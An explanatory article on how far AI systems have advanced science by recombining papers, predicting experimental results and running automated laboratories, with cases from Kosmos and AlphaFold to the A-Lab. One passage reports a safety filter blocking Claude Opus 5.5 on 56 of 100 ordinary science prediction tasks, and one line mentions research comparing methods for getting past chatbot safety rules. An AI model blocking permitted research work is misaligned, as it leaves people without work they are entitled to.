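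**Liver scarring.** Gary Peltz at Stanford asked the system for new ways to treat liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue. It proposed three kinds of target. Peltz's team tested drugs on small lumps of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. Drugs for two of the three reduced scarring, but drugs for two targets Peltz had chosen himself didn't. Both successes had precedents. One of the targets was a protein called BRD4, and Ning Ding and colleagues had published "BRD4 is a novel therapeutic target for liver fibrosis" in 2015. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told New Scientist that the drugs were well known for this effect and that nothing here was new.

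**Bacterial gene transfer.** The result that got the most attention involved work by José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London. They study pieces of DNA that hide inside bacteria and spread by building their own protein shells. Their team had spent years working out how identical pieces got into very different species. They had found, but not yet published, that the pieces attach their shells to tails from several kinds of virus, and that the tail determines which bacteria a particle can infect. The co-scientist gave this explanation as its top suggestion after two days.

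News reports said AI had solved in two days a problem that had taken scientists a decade. New Scientist then reported that the system had been given the team's own 2023 paper, which already described these pieces of DNA taking tails from viruses. The remaining step was to suppose that they take tails from viruses of more than one species. Penadés said that everything had been published, but in different bits, and the system had put them together.

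That is still an achievement, and it is what Swanson did. But comparing two days with a decade is misleading, because the laboratory spent much of that decade doing the experiments that produced the 2023 paper and then testing the answer. The prompt also contained the right question, and finding that is often the hardest part. The system produced five hypotheses, and nobody would have known that the top one was right without the Imperial team's unpublished results.

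### Robin and the ageing eye

Robin is a system from FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco. Its designers connected its reading of papers to experiments that test its suggestions. In May 2025 they reported using it on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness with few treatments.

Robin searched the literature for possible causes and suggested helping the cells behind the retina clear away waste, a job they do less well with age. It then proposed about 30 drugs. People tested some of them on cells in a dish, and Robin analysed the results. Most had little effect, but one laboratory compound that blocks an enzyme called ROCK helped the cells take up more waste. Robin suggested measuring which genes the compound switched on, and then proposed a second set of drugs. The best of these was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already prescribe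 as eye drops for glaucoma.

Robin used published papers to decide where to start, but it relied mostly on measurements to narrow down its 30 ideas. It hadn't found in the papers which idea was worth pursuing, and learned this from the first round of experiments. The whole process took about ten weeks, and people did all the laboratory work.

The idea wasn't completely new. Souska Zandi and colleagues had linked ROCK to macular degeneration in 2015, although they were studying immune cells and the "wet" form of the disease. Nobody has shown that ripasudil helps people with dry macular degeneration. The evidence comes from cells in a dish, and is weaker than the evidence for Swanson's idea after the 1989 trial.

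### Kosmos

FutureHouse later set up a company, Edison Scientific, which released Kosmos in November 2025. Given a dataset and a research goal, Kosmos spends up to 12 hours switching between reading papers and analysing the data. Ludovico Mitchener and colleagues reported that Kosmos read 1,500 papers and wrote 42,000 lines of code in a typical run.

The Kosmos paper describes seven findings. Three repeated conclusions that human researchers had already reached but that Kosmos hadn't looked up during its run. The paper presents the other four as new, on topics such as heart disease and Alzheimer's.

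Outside scientists checked 102 statements from Kosmos's reports and judged 79 per cent of them accurate. Statements describing an analysis of the data were right about 86 per cent of the time, but those combining evidence into an interpretation were right only 58 per cent of the time. The second figure matters most for recombination. Even at 79 per cent, if errors were independent, the statements behind a conclusion that rested on five of them would all be right only about a third of the time. Edison Scientific also warned that Kosmos often pursues results that are statistically significant but scientifically unimportant.

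Kosmos is also a poor example of discovery from papers alone, because people gave it measurements. In one of the three repeated findings, it worked out from solar-cell manufacturing records that humidity during heating had the biggest effect on how well the cells worked. The battery company's chemists had a similar problem with damp air but, unlike the solar-cell makers, hadn't recorded the humidity. The solar-cell makers would still have to vary the humidity on purpose to be sure it was the cause.

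### The Erdős problems

In October 2025, GPT-5 found papers that solved ten Erdős problems listed as open, and an OpenAI manager announced the results as if GPT-5 had solved the problems itself. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists the problems, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". Part of the confusion came from the word "open", which Bloom explained he uses when he personally doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem.

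Each solution was already complete in the literature, so these searches didn't recombine anything. They were still useful, since specialists had missed the papers, sometimes because the papers used different terms or were about another question.

The episode also shows why it is hard to confirm that a discovery is new. Failing to find the same result in an earlier paper is only weak evidence that nobody has published it. A system trained on millions of papers may also reproduce an idea without recording its source. In mathematics, mistaking an old result for a new one mainly affects who gets the credit, but in biology a team may spend months repeating another team's tests.

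### The enzyme dispute

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) makes a more ambitious claim. Scientists discovered CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, after noticing an odd pattern of repeated DNA in bacteria. Anthropic wanted to know whether its model Claude could notice something similar "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

The search focused on reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a New York Times report, Zimmer says the researchers gave Claude five known examples and told it to search public gene databases. In *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, Goel (2026) says about 950 copies of Claude examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours, picked out 3,500 candidates and wrote detailed reports on 20.

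In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe an enzyme in jumbo phages, which are unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. They report that the enzyme's gene is next to a partner gene and a row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long. The company named the system ART, but nobody knows what it does.

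Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) reports that a 2021 paper on a virus from American pig farms had already identified the enzyme and suggested an associated RNA, but hadn't described the repeats or the partner gene. Claude found those two parts using DNA that had been public for five years.

A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. Zimmer reports that Mestre found the enzymes in 2022 and is named as a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. His group had found the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement but hadn't published them. However, they had shared drafts of a paper and his dissertation with Claude, which they used for writing and coding.

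Mestre suspects that his work influenced the search. He points to the system itself and to Claude going back to the same 2022 experiment that his group had used to show that the viruses make RNA from the repeats. Anthropic says that it didn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't see them. Mestre told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that he couldn't show that the company had taken his work. He thought it more likely that the search had more human guidance than the word "autonomous" suggests.

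There is some evidence that Claude could have found the repeats without him. Anthropic tested seven of its models, and according to Infobae, the four most capable noticed the repeats in at least 90 per cent of attempts when the relevant DNA was in the prompt. When the models had to open files and use analysis tools, one model's success rate fell to 32 per cent, often because it never looked at a long enough stretch to see two repeats. But the test only measured whether models notice the pattern once they have the right DNA. It doesn't explain why Claude chose that enzyme from more than 200,000, or rule out Mestre's concern about training data.

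Better evidence came the same week from another team, which included Stanford researchers. They posted similar repeats beside another family of enzymes, which they had found with a model trained only on DNA. That model's training data couldn't have included a dissertation, which makes an independent discovery by Claude more believable, though not certain. Outsiders can't settle the question without Anthropic's training data and the exact prompts, which the company hadn't described when Zimmer wrote.

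The dispute over credit matters less to how far recombination can go, because either way a program can connect a public DNA sequence, a 2021 paper and data from a 2022 experiment, and find something that most specialists hadn't seen. But somebody had to sequence the virus and run the infection experiment first. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* lists what remains to be tested, including whether the enzyme works, whether it uses the RNA from the repeats and how it helps the virus. Reading more papers seems unlikely to answer those questions.

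### Vaults in bacteria

Anthropic's next project involved more laboratory work. *Investigating vault particles with Claude* (November 2026) is about vaults, which are hollow, barrel-shaped particles found by the thousand in human cells. Biologists discovered them in 1986 and still don't know what they are for.

Claude helped the team search 15 billion predicted proteins for relatives of the main vault protein, and found candidates in 29 large groups of bacteria, four groups of archaea (another kind of single-celled organism) and some viruses. iXBT's *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026) gives the results of the tests that followed:

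| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Genes chosen for testing | 44 |
| Genes that produced a usable protein | 15 |
| Proteins that formed vault-like particles | 7 |

Researchers made the genes and put them into bacteria, so the numbers in this funnel come from physical tests. Five out of six candidates (29 genes) failed, most because they didn't yield a protein that the team could purify. Those genes may still make vaults in their own organisms.

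Outside biologists thought the laboratory work was the important part. Edward Marcotte of the University of Texas said that earlier research had already pointed to vault proteins in bacteria and viruses, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026). The advance was showing that these proteins really form particles. Leonard Rome, who helped discover vaults and now advises the project, found it hard to say how much of the success was due to Claude and how much to the company's money. Mestre again called the overlap with his own work suspicious, and Anthropic again denied using it.

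Claude also helped in the laboratory to cut the time for purifying the particles from three days to about 90 minutes. But it made mistakes that its reading had not prevented. Dir.bg's *Anthropic използва Claude, за да разкрие непозната структура на бактериален протеин* reports that Claude recommended an additive that stopped DNA from getting into the cells, and the team lost two weeks as a result.

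### When reading stopped being enough

These cases needed new measurements at different points:

| Case | What was already known | What needed a new experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Fish oil | Both links, in separate papers | Whether patients improve |
| Baricitinib | The drug and its target | Whether fewer patients die |
| Co-scientist, bacteria | Tail stealing, in the prompt | Which of five answers is right |
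| Robin | A link between ROCK and the wet form | Which drugs work in cells, and later in patients |
| Kosmos | The dataset | Whether the patterns are causes |
| Erdős problems | The complete solutions | Nothing |
| ART | The enzyme and the DNA | What the system does |
| Vaults | Signs of similar proteins in bacteria | Whether the proteins form particles |

Recombining published papers has produced real discoveries, but they are mostly modest and close to something already in print. Outside mathematics, none was secure until someone made a new measurement, and several still aren't. So far, recombination has mainly helped researchers choose what to measure.

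That could still save the battery company a lot of time. If it tested its 528 crystals in random order, it would reach the best one after 26 days on average. If a program that had read every battery paper ranked that crystal in its top 50, the company would reach it within five days. To stop there, though, the company would need to know that the crystal was the best of the 528, which it couldn't learn from the ranking alone.

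## Can AI predict the results of experiments nobody has run?

A ranking of the battery company's 528 crystals is only useful if the program can predict a measurement before anyone makes it. Researchers can test this by describing an experiment to a model, asking for the outcome, and comparing the answer with the laboratory result. This test includes the model's wrong predictions, which reports of hypotheses drawn from the literature tend to leave out.

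If a model trained on existing records usually predicts the results of one kind of experiment correctly, scientists can skip most experiments of that kind and run a few as spot checks. If its predictions are usually wrong, scientists can't tell from that alone whether the records lack the answer or the model failed to work it out from them.

The test works only if the model hasn't already read the result. Unpublished results are the safest choice, but they are hard to get. Most researchers use papers published after the model's training data ended and switch off web search or limit it to older papers. This can still fail if an earlier preprint described the same finding.

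### Choosing between two abstracts

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) introduced an early test, BrainBench, in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They took 200 recent abstracts from the Journal of Neuroscience and wrote a second version of each with a different result. For example, a drug that had improved memory might now impair it. The test was to pick the original. The researchers counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice.

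The models averaged 81.4 per cent on BrainBench, and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4 per cent. Counting only those who knew most about each topic raised the human score to 66.2 per cent. To check for memorization, the team looked for passages that a model could predict easily but an ordinary compression program could not shrink much. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts didn't. The models also did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones.

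Picking the original abstract is much easier than predicting what an experiment will find, because the correct finding is one of two options and guessing gets half the answers right. Scientists also write abstracts after they know the result, so the opening sentences often lead up to it. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered passage, so they were using the rest of the abstract. They may have drawn on the methods, or just noticed which ending suited the opening. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text written backwards also did very well on BrainBench, so a high score doesn't require reading in anything like the way a scientist does.

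### Stating the result unaided

In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) measured how much answer options help models predict experimental results. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions about experiments and asked the models to state the result in their own words. Accuracy fell for almost every family of models.

The full *SciPredict* test has 405 questions in physics, biology and chemistry, all from papers that first appeared after 31 March 2025. About 40 per cent of the questions offer three or four options, and the rest require a written prediction or a number. Somebody who guessed on the multiple-choice questions and got everything else wrong would score 10 to 13 per cent. The models couldn't search the web. According to Scale AI's leaderboard, the best of 15 models, Gemini 3 Pro, scored about 25 per cent and the worst about 15. Human experts answering questions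 in their own fields scored about 20. None of the models is newer than December 2025.

The experts were much better than the models at knowing which results they could predict. Both rated each question from 1 to 5 for how well anyone could answer it without doing the experiment. The experts correctly answered about 5 per cent of the questions they rated lowest and about 80 per cent of those they rated highest. The models scored about 20 per cent whatever rating they gave. For a company deciding which experiments to skip, these uninformative ratings are a bigger problem than the models' low average score. But the models did better on the questions that the experts had rated as predictable, so a chemist could help decide when to rely on a model.

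Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested AI on whole scientific advances instead of single measurements, using 4,760 cases from January 2024 to March 2026. For advances after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 picked the right method from a list 79 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. When it had to propose a method itself, its proposals averaged 5.0 out of 10, and 3.3 for how closely they matched what the scientists had done.

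On yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would happen by a given date, GPT-5.4 was right 49 per cent of the time, while always answering "no" would have scored 57 per cent. This does not by itself show that AI can't predict new results, because the model did almost as badly on advances from before its training data ended, which it could have read about. The answers also depend on whether anyone gets the money to try the experiment, and a model could understand the science perfectly without knowing that. Giving models access to older papers improved their forecasts, so some of the misses came from failing to use published work.

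### Ranking unpublished experiments

The newest laboratory test, from November 2026, gives models far more help. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, let AI systems search the web, write programs and run simulations for up to eight hours. Each system then predicted how a set of experiments would rank by measured outcome, such as the yields of 13 versions of one chemical reaction. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one averages 0 and a reversed one scores −1.

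One hundred tasks are based on published papers and 16 on unpublished experiments. For the published ones, the team removed the names of the source studies, recorded every search, and told the systems to stop if they came across the results. The team kept the measurements on a separate computer. Systems that came across details identifying the source study had no detectable advantage.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best on the published tasks, scoring 0.48, but a safety filter blocked it on 56 of the 100. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.43 on the full set. Across all the systems, a typical run put 64 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The team chose these tasks partly because Astra did poorly on them, so the scores may understate how predictable ordinary experiments are. However, the team did not use model scores to choose the unpublished tasks, and the systems that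 completed at least nine of them still averaged only 0.21 to 0.41.

Two of the unpublished tasks are close to the battery company's problem. The laboratory dissolved the same lithium salt in different liquids. All thirteen systems ranked ten of the solutions by conductivity almost perfectly, scoring between 0.89 and 0.95. Twelve systems ranked eight solutions by the range of voltages they could withstand, but scored between −0.55 and 0.07. Conductivity depends largely on properties that chemists have measured for generations, such as how thick the liquid is. The voltage range also depends on reactions at the surface of the electrode and on where the researcher decides that a current has started. This probably makes it harder to predict, but one ranking of eight solutions is too little evidence to be sure.

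Astra scored no better at its highest setting than at its medium one, though it typically ran nearly five times as long. The systems' rankings also agreed with one another more than with the measurements (0.52 compared with 0.33), so a consensus among several models could be misleading. When the systems ran simulations, they often calculated something that was easy to compute but had little to do with the result.

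Even a mediocre ranking can save time. Suppose a program ranked the company's 528 crystals with a score of 0.48, and both the predictions and the true conductivities followed bell curves. The best crystal would be in the top 35 or so about half the time, and testing those would take three or four days. But to have a 95 per cent chance of including the best one, the company would have to test roughly 250 crystals, which would take 25 days.

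### Surveys and research ideas

Models have done better at predicting some experiments on people. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 play many different Americans answering a survey. Each original experiment had given groups of participants different messages or questions to measure how much this changed their answers. Hewitt and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same material and compared its simulated answers across the groups.

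Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the results of social science experiments. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, and GPT-4 did at least as well as human forecasters. Its accuracy stayed high for unpublished studies, which it couldn't have read. The later version of the paper, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 70 experiments with 119,330 participants.

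A high correlation doesn't mean that the predicted effects were the right size, because doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged. These experiments also suit a language model unusually well. The participants read text and answered questions about their views, which people have written about extensively. The experiments averaged about 1,700 participants each, so chance differences between individuals mostly cancel out.

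*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can predict which of two machine learning ideas will work better. It used 1,585 pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting past a chatbot's safety rules. At least one idea in each pair came out after the model's training data ended, and the model could look up only older papers.

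GPT-4.1 got about 52 per cent right, and 77 per cent after further training on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons. Training it on its own written explanations instead of the outcomes didn't help. The team asked 25 specialists to judge 45 of the harder pairs, with five voting on each. The specialists got 48.9 per cent right and the trained system got 64.4 per cent, a difference of only seven pairs. On unpublished ideas, the system got 63.6 per cent.

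*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) similarly reports that small models trained on past outcomes did at least as well as much larger general ones. The same approach works for surveys. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 past experiments, which improved the models' predictions for studies they had never seen.

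### AlphaFold and the Protein Data Bank

Predicting the shapes of proteins is the best-known case where a program made many measurements unnecessary. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what it does. Every two years since 1994, researchers have held a contest called CASP. Contestants receive the amino acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet released, and they predict the shapes.

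In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2's typical error in placing a protein's backbone was about one ten-millionth of a millimetre, less than the width of an atom. The next best program's error was nearly three times as large.

AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven. The archive's managers estimate that measuring a typical structure costs about $100,000, so measuring them all again would cost around $17 billion. Laboratories around the world had deposited their results in a common format, usually because journals and funders required it. Few other fields have a comparable archive.

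AlphaFold also used the sequences of related proteins from many species. If a change at one position in the chain tends to come with a change at another, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein. In a 2021 paper, John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind reported that AlphaFold's accuracy fell sharply when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare.

How closely a new case resembles past measurements matters too. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how small molecules such as drugs attach to proteins. Peter Škrinjar and colleagues tested it and similar programs on structures that came out after their training. The programs did well when a new case resembled one in the training data, and much worse when it didn't.

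### How cells respond to genetic changes

Biologists also want to predict what happens inside a cell when they turn a gene up or down. Changing one gene can alter the activity of thousands of others. Several teams have trained large models on measurements from millions of cells, hoping the models would learn enough about how genes work together to predict the effects of new changes.

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven such models with very simple methods. It used data from an experiment on leukaemia cells in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the other pairs.

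The simple method combined the two separate effects. If turning up gene A doubles the activity of gene X, and turning up gene B triples it, the method predicts that doing both will multiply it by six. Every model had a larger error than this method. The difficult cases, about 4 per cent of the measurements, were those where the two genes together did something unexpected. None of the models was better at finding these cases than a method that always predicted no change.

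The team also tested the models on genes that had not been altered in their training data. None of these models consistently did better than simply predicting that every new gene would have the average effect of those already tested. A simple linear model trained on similar experiments in a different type of cell consistently did best. Training on measurements of cells that were observed but not altered helped only a little.

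Later studies have had mixed results. *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as the established models on ten datasets. But *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, points to newer comparisons that favour the large models on some measures of accuracy, and concludes that the "jury is still out". The choice of measure matters a lot because most genes barely respond to any one change, so a method can have a low average error while missing the few responses that biologists care about.

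Much larger experimental datasets have appeared since these models were built. Tahoe-100M, released in 2025, measured 100 million cells from 50 cancer cell lines, each descended from one patient's cancer, after about 1,100 drug treatments. The same year, Abhinav Adduri and colleagues at the Arc Institute, a research organization in California, trained a model called State on this and other experiments, and reported that it was clearly better than earlier models at identifying which genes respond. State also had a new design, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the data. Tahoe-100M's 100 million cells also cover only about 55,000 combinations of cell line and treatment, so most of the cells are repeats.

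Existing models can still help biologists choose what to test first. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) used records of 1,389 experiments in which biologists had altered many genes to see which ones affected something such as a cell's survival. A model suggested genes to test, received the results and made new suggestions. General language models were useful for their knowledge of biology, but didn't adjust their suggestions much as results came in. A system trained to learn from such results made better use of them.

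### What makes a result predictable?

AI's successful predictions have drawn on many measurements from similar past experiments. In three very different subjects, survey experiments, machine-learning ideas and genetic changes, training on the outcomes of such experiments improved predictions much more than general text or unrelated observations did. Where models fail because they lack these outcomes, more books and web pages are unlikely to help.

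For a prediction to work, the new case also has to resemble the old ones. The drug molecules that AlphaFold 3 places badly are unlike those in its training data, and the linear model for genetic changes did best on genes that behaved similarly in both types of cell. Scientists often choose an experiment because it is unlike anything they have done before, which makes its result harder to predict.

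Measurement noise limits how well even a perfect forecaster can score. If the results of an experiment and its repeat have a correlation of only 0.5, a program that knew every true value would have a correlation of about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5) with either set. A low score may therefore mean that the measurements are unreliable, rather than that the records lack the answer. Protein shapes are easier in this respect because most proteins fold into much the same shape in any laboratory.

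The battery company is badly placed on all three counts. In 2023, Cameron Hargreaves and colleagues published an 820-entry database of measured conductivities for solid lithium conductors. AlphaFold could learn from about 200 times as many structures. Laboratories measuring the same material can get values that differ by a factor of four. A solid that conducts much better than any known one may well be unlike anything in the database. A model could still help the company decide which crystals to test first, but the surest way to improve its forecasts would be to make and measure more solids, including those that turn out to conduct badly.

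## What do automated laboratories add?

An automated laboratory could make and measure those extra solids around the clock. Software chooses an experiment, machines carry out most of it, and a model uses the result to choose the next one. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A laboratory therefore needs a good rule for choosing tests.

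### Choosing the next experiment

A common rule is to pick the experiment with the largest expected information gain, which is the uncertainty before the experiment minus the average uncertainty after it:

Expected gain = H(X) − Σ P(y) × H(X | y)

X is the unknown answer, and H is uncertainty in bits. The sum covers every possible reading, y, and weights the uncertainty left after each one by that reading's probability. The full formula gives the mutual information between the answer and the reading, calculated before the measurement.

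Suppose the battery company has 1,024 bottles of powder and knows that exactly one is contaminated. If every bottle is equally likely to be the contaminated one, the company's uncertainty is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. A technician could mix a pinch from 512 of the bottles and test the mixture. Either result leaves 512 possible bottles, or 9 bits of uncertainty, so the test gains one bit. By halving the remaining bottles each time, the technician can find the contaminated one in ten tests. Testing a single bottle gains only 0.011 bits, because it will almost certainly be clean, and testing the bottles one by one takes about 512 tests on average.

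Now suppose each reading is wrong 10 per cent of the time. After a test, the company has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which half contains the contaminant, and 9 bits about which bottle it is within that half:

10 − (0.47 + 9) = 0.53 bits

At 0.53 bits a test, removing all 10 bits of uncertainty takes at least 19 tests on average, and getting close to that minimum requires careful design. A company that ran each of the ten original tests once would find the right bottle only 35 per cent of the time. Running each test three times and taking the majority result would require 30 tests and still fail about a quarter of the time.

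Crystals are harder to search than bottles because you can't mix 264 of them together and measure their conductivity. Each measurement is more like testing a single bottle, unless a model can use the result to revise its predictions for similar crystals. Time also matters, since the noisy test provides about twice as much information per day as a perfect one if it takes six hours and the perfect one takes 24.

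The rule works only if the right answer is on the list. If the contaminant came from the furnace, every mixture of powders would test clean, and the program would wrongly identify the one bottle it had never included as the source.

Choosing experiments well can save a lot of money. In 2004, Ross King and colleagues described a robot that worked out what yeast genes do. It chose experiments using a similar rule that also took their cost into account. This method cost about a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment, and about a hundredth as much as choosing at random.

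### The A-Lab's disputed materials

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory makes inorganic powders, the kind of material the battery company needs. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) used it to try to make 57 compounds that should be stable, or very nearly so, according to calculations.

For each compound, one model proposed up to five recipes by analogy with published ones, and another chose the temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the ingredients, baked them in one of four furnaces, ground up the product and X-rayed it. If the target made up less than half of the product, another program proposed a new recipe. It used a growing list of ingredient pairs known to react with each other to skip recipes that would lead to a known failure.

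In 17 days, the A-Lab tried 353 recipes, of which only 30 per cent worked, and made 36 of its 57 target compounds. On this evidence, learning from experiments was useful, but most of the success came from published knowledge. Thirty of the 36 compounds came from recipes based on published ones, and learning from failed attempts added the other six.

The original version of the paper claimed more, reporting 41 "novel" compounds out of 58. In 2024, Josh Leeman and colleagues argued that the A-Lab hadn't discovered any new materials. They thought about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds, a problem GNoME's list also had. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, had already replied to early criticism online. According to Chemistry World, he accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory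 could do.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues have since corrected the paper. In *Author Correction*, they explain that "novel" meant new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily new to science. They also removed one compound because it had been in the training data. When they rechecked the other 40 reported successes by hand, they confirmed 36, but X-rays alone were inconclusive for the remaining four. Peer reviewers assessed this analysis. The confirmed samples weren't necessarily pure, and the team counted partly disordered versions of a target as successes.

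These results make the battery company's task look harder. The A-Lab needed about six recipes per target and tried about 21 recipes a day. At those rates, the company would need about 157 days instead of 53 to work through 528 crystals, and it would still make fewer than two-thirds of them. The A-Lab also handled its samples in open air, which would spoil many of the sulphides that conduct lithium best.

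The A-Lab now measures how well some of its battery powders conduct ions, as Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*. He says the lab works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. People still set the direction of the research, and when a rack jams at night, the system alerts a graduate student, who can log in and try to fix it.

### GPT-5 and cheaper protein

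The largest well-documented recent project is in biology. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, in which technicians break open bacteria and use the contents to make a protein in a tube. The mixture includes DNA, salts, sugars and other ingredients, and the best amount of one often depends on the amounts of the others.

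GPT-5 designed plates with 78 different mixtures, each repeated four times. A program rejected designs that the robots couldn't carry out. The robots then filled the plates, left them for about 20 hours and measured a glowing protein. GPT-5 analysed the results and designed more plates. Over six rounds in six months, the team ran 480 of these plates with 29,527 different mixtures. (The paper also gives a total of 36,000 mixtures without explaining the difference.)

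The cheapest mixture made protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the $698 for the best earlier recipe, which Olsen and colleagues published in 2025. About half of the saving came from a higher yield, 3.04 grams per litre instead of 2.39, and the rest from a mixture that cost less per litre.

It is harder to say how much of the saving was due to GPT-5. The bacterial contents and the DNA made up more than 90 per cent of the cost of the earlier recipe, and using less of both accounts for about five-sixths of the reduction in cost per litre. The standard procedure put the same amount of each in every well, so GPT-5 didn't choose those amounts. But it did have to find mixtures that still produced a lot of protein with less of these expensive ingredients.

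As the work went on, people also improved the process by changing the DNA, preparing the bacterial contents better, and adjusting several solutions so that the robots could measure them out accurately. At first, repeats of the same mixture often differed by more than 40 per cent. After these changes, the typical variation was 17 per cent.

Results improved sharply in the fourth round, but by then the team had made several changes at once. GPT-5 now had internet access, data-analysis tools, more detailed measurements and Olsen's paper, as well as the better DNA and bacterial contents. Nobody ran the same plates with a person or a standard optimization program choosing the mixtures, so the experiment can't separate these effects. There is some evidence that GPT-5 contributed its own ideas. Before seeing Olsen's paper, it suggested several of the ingredients that had made Olsen's recipe cheaper.

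Smith and colleagues compared their costs with Olsen's published figures instead of making both recipes side by side. They made their own best mixtures by hand in larger tubes, with four repeats of each. One of the recipes worked less well for other proteins. Of the 12 they tried, a standard test detected six and a more sensitive one detected nine. In June 2026, Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* reported that the paper had not yet gone through peer review.

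### Other results from 2025 and 2026

A chemistry project had a better check on its result. R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* describes how GPT-5.4 proposed adding a mild oxidant to a reaction that drug chemists often use but struggle to run reliably. An automated laboratory at the company Molecule.one ran 10,080 reactions over two rounds, and the average yield rose from 16.6 to 25.2 per cent. Chemists then repeated 14 representative combinations of ingredients by hand. The yield was higher for 11 of them and more than doubled for eight. This result also comes from a preprint, and people wrote the prompts, approved and corrected the experiments, and wrote the paper.

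The peer-reviewed results are varied:

- **A fuel-cell catalyst.** Zhen Zhang, Ju Li and colleagues at MIT published a system called CRESt in Nature in 2025. It tried more than 900 combinations of ingredients and ran 3,500 electrical tests in three months. The best catalyst, which contained eight elements, produced 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. Part of that gain came from replacing an expensive metal with cheaper ones. Li called CRESt an assistant to researchers, not a replacement for them.
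- **Yeast under stress.** A system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden generated 1,933 hypotheses from about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast and new chemical measurements. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*, the researchers tested hypotheses about only five of the 16 amino acids involved. One finding was that a related compound partly protects yeast from formic acid. People handled some of the physical work and set the limits of the search.

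A percentage can also make a result sound better than it is. In *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (2025), software agents improved a way of building DNA one letter at a time, until each step worked 97.7 per cent of the time on an eight-letter strand. At that rate, only about 10 per cent of 100-letter strands would be complete. The older chemical method usually works more than 99 per cent of the time at each step.

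In a later project, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon and Molecule.one's system developed a new way to join carbon atoms. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that the system planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes, but the whole project took 31 days. Most of the reactions failed at first. Chemists found that some ingredients were incompatible and helped correct the conditions. The project ended with 52 compounds, 39 of which weren't in two large commercial catalogues.

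In these projects, people usually chose the goal and approved or repaired the experiments. The machines mainly helped by running far more tests than a person could. That is valuable when the best mixture depends on many ingredients at once, but most of these results are better recipes rather than answers to long-standing scientific questions.

### Periodic Labs, Lila Sciences and public programmes

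Periodic Labs wants automated laboratories to discover new facts as well as improve recipes. Its founders include Liam Fedus, formerly of OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who worked on both GNoME and the A-Lab. According to Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*, the company argues that the most valuable facts for new science aren't in any text because nobody has run the experiments. In its launch statement, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), the company adds that each experiment can produce gigabytes of data and that its laboratories will record failures too.

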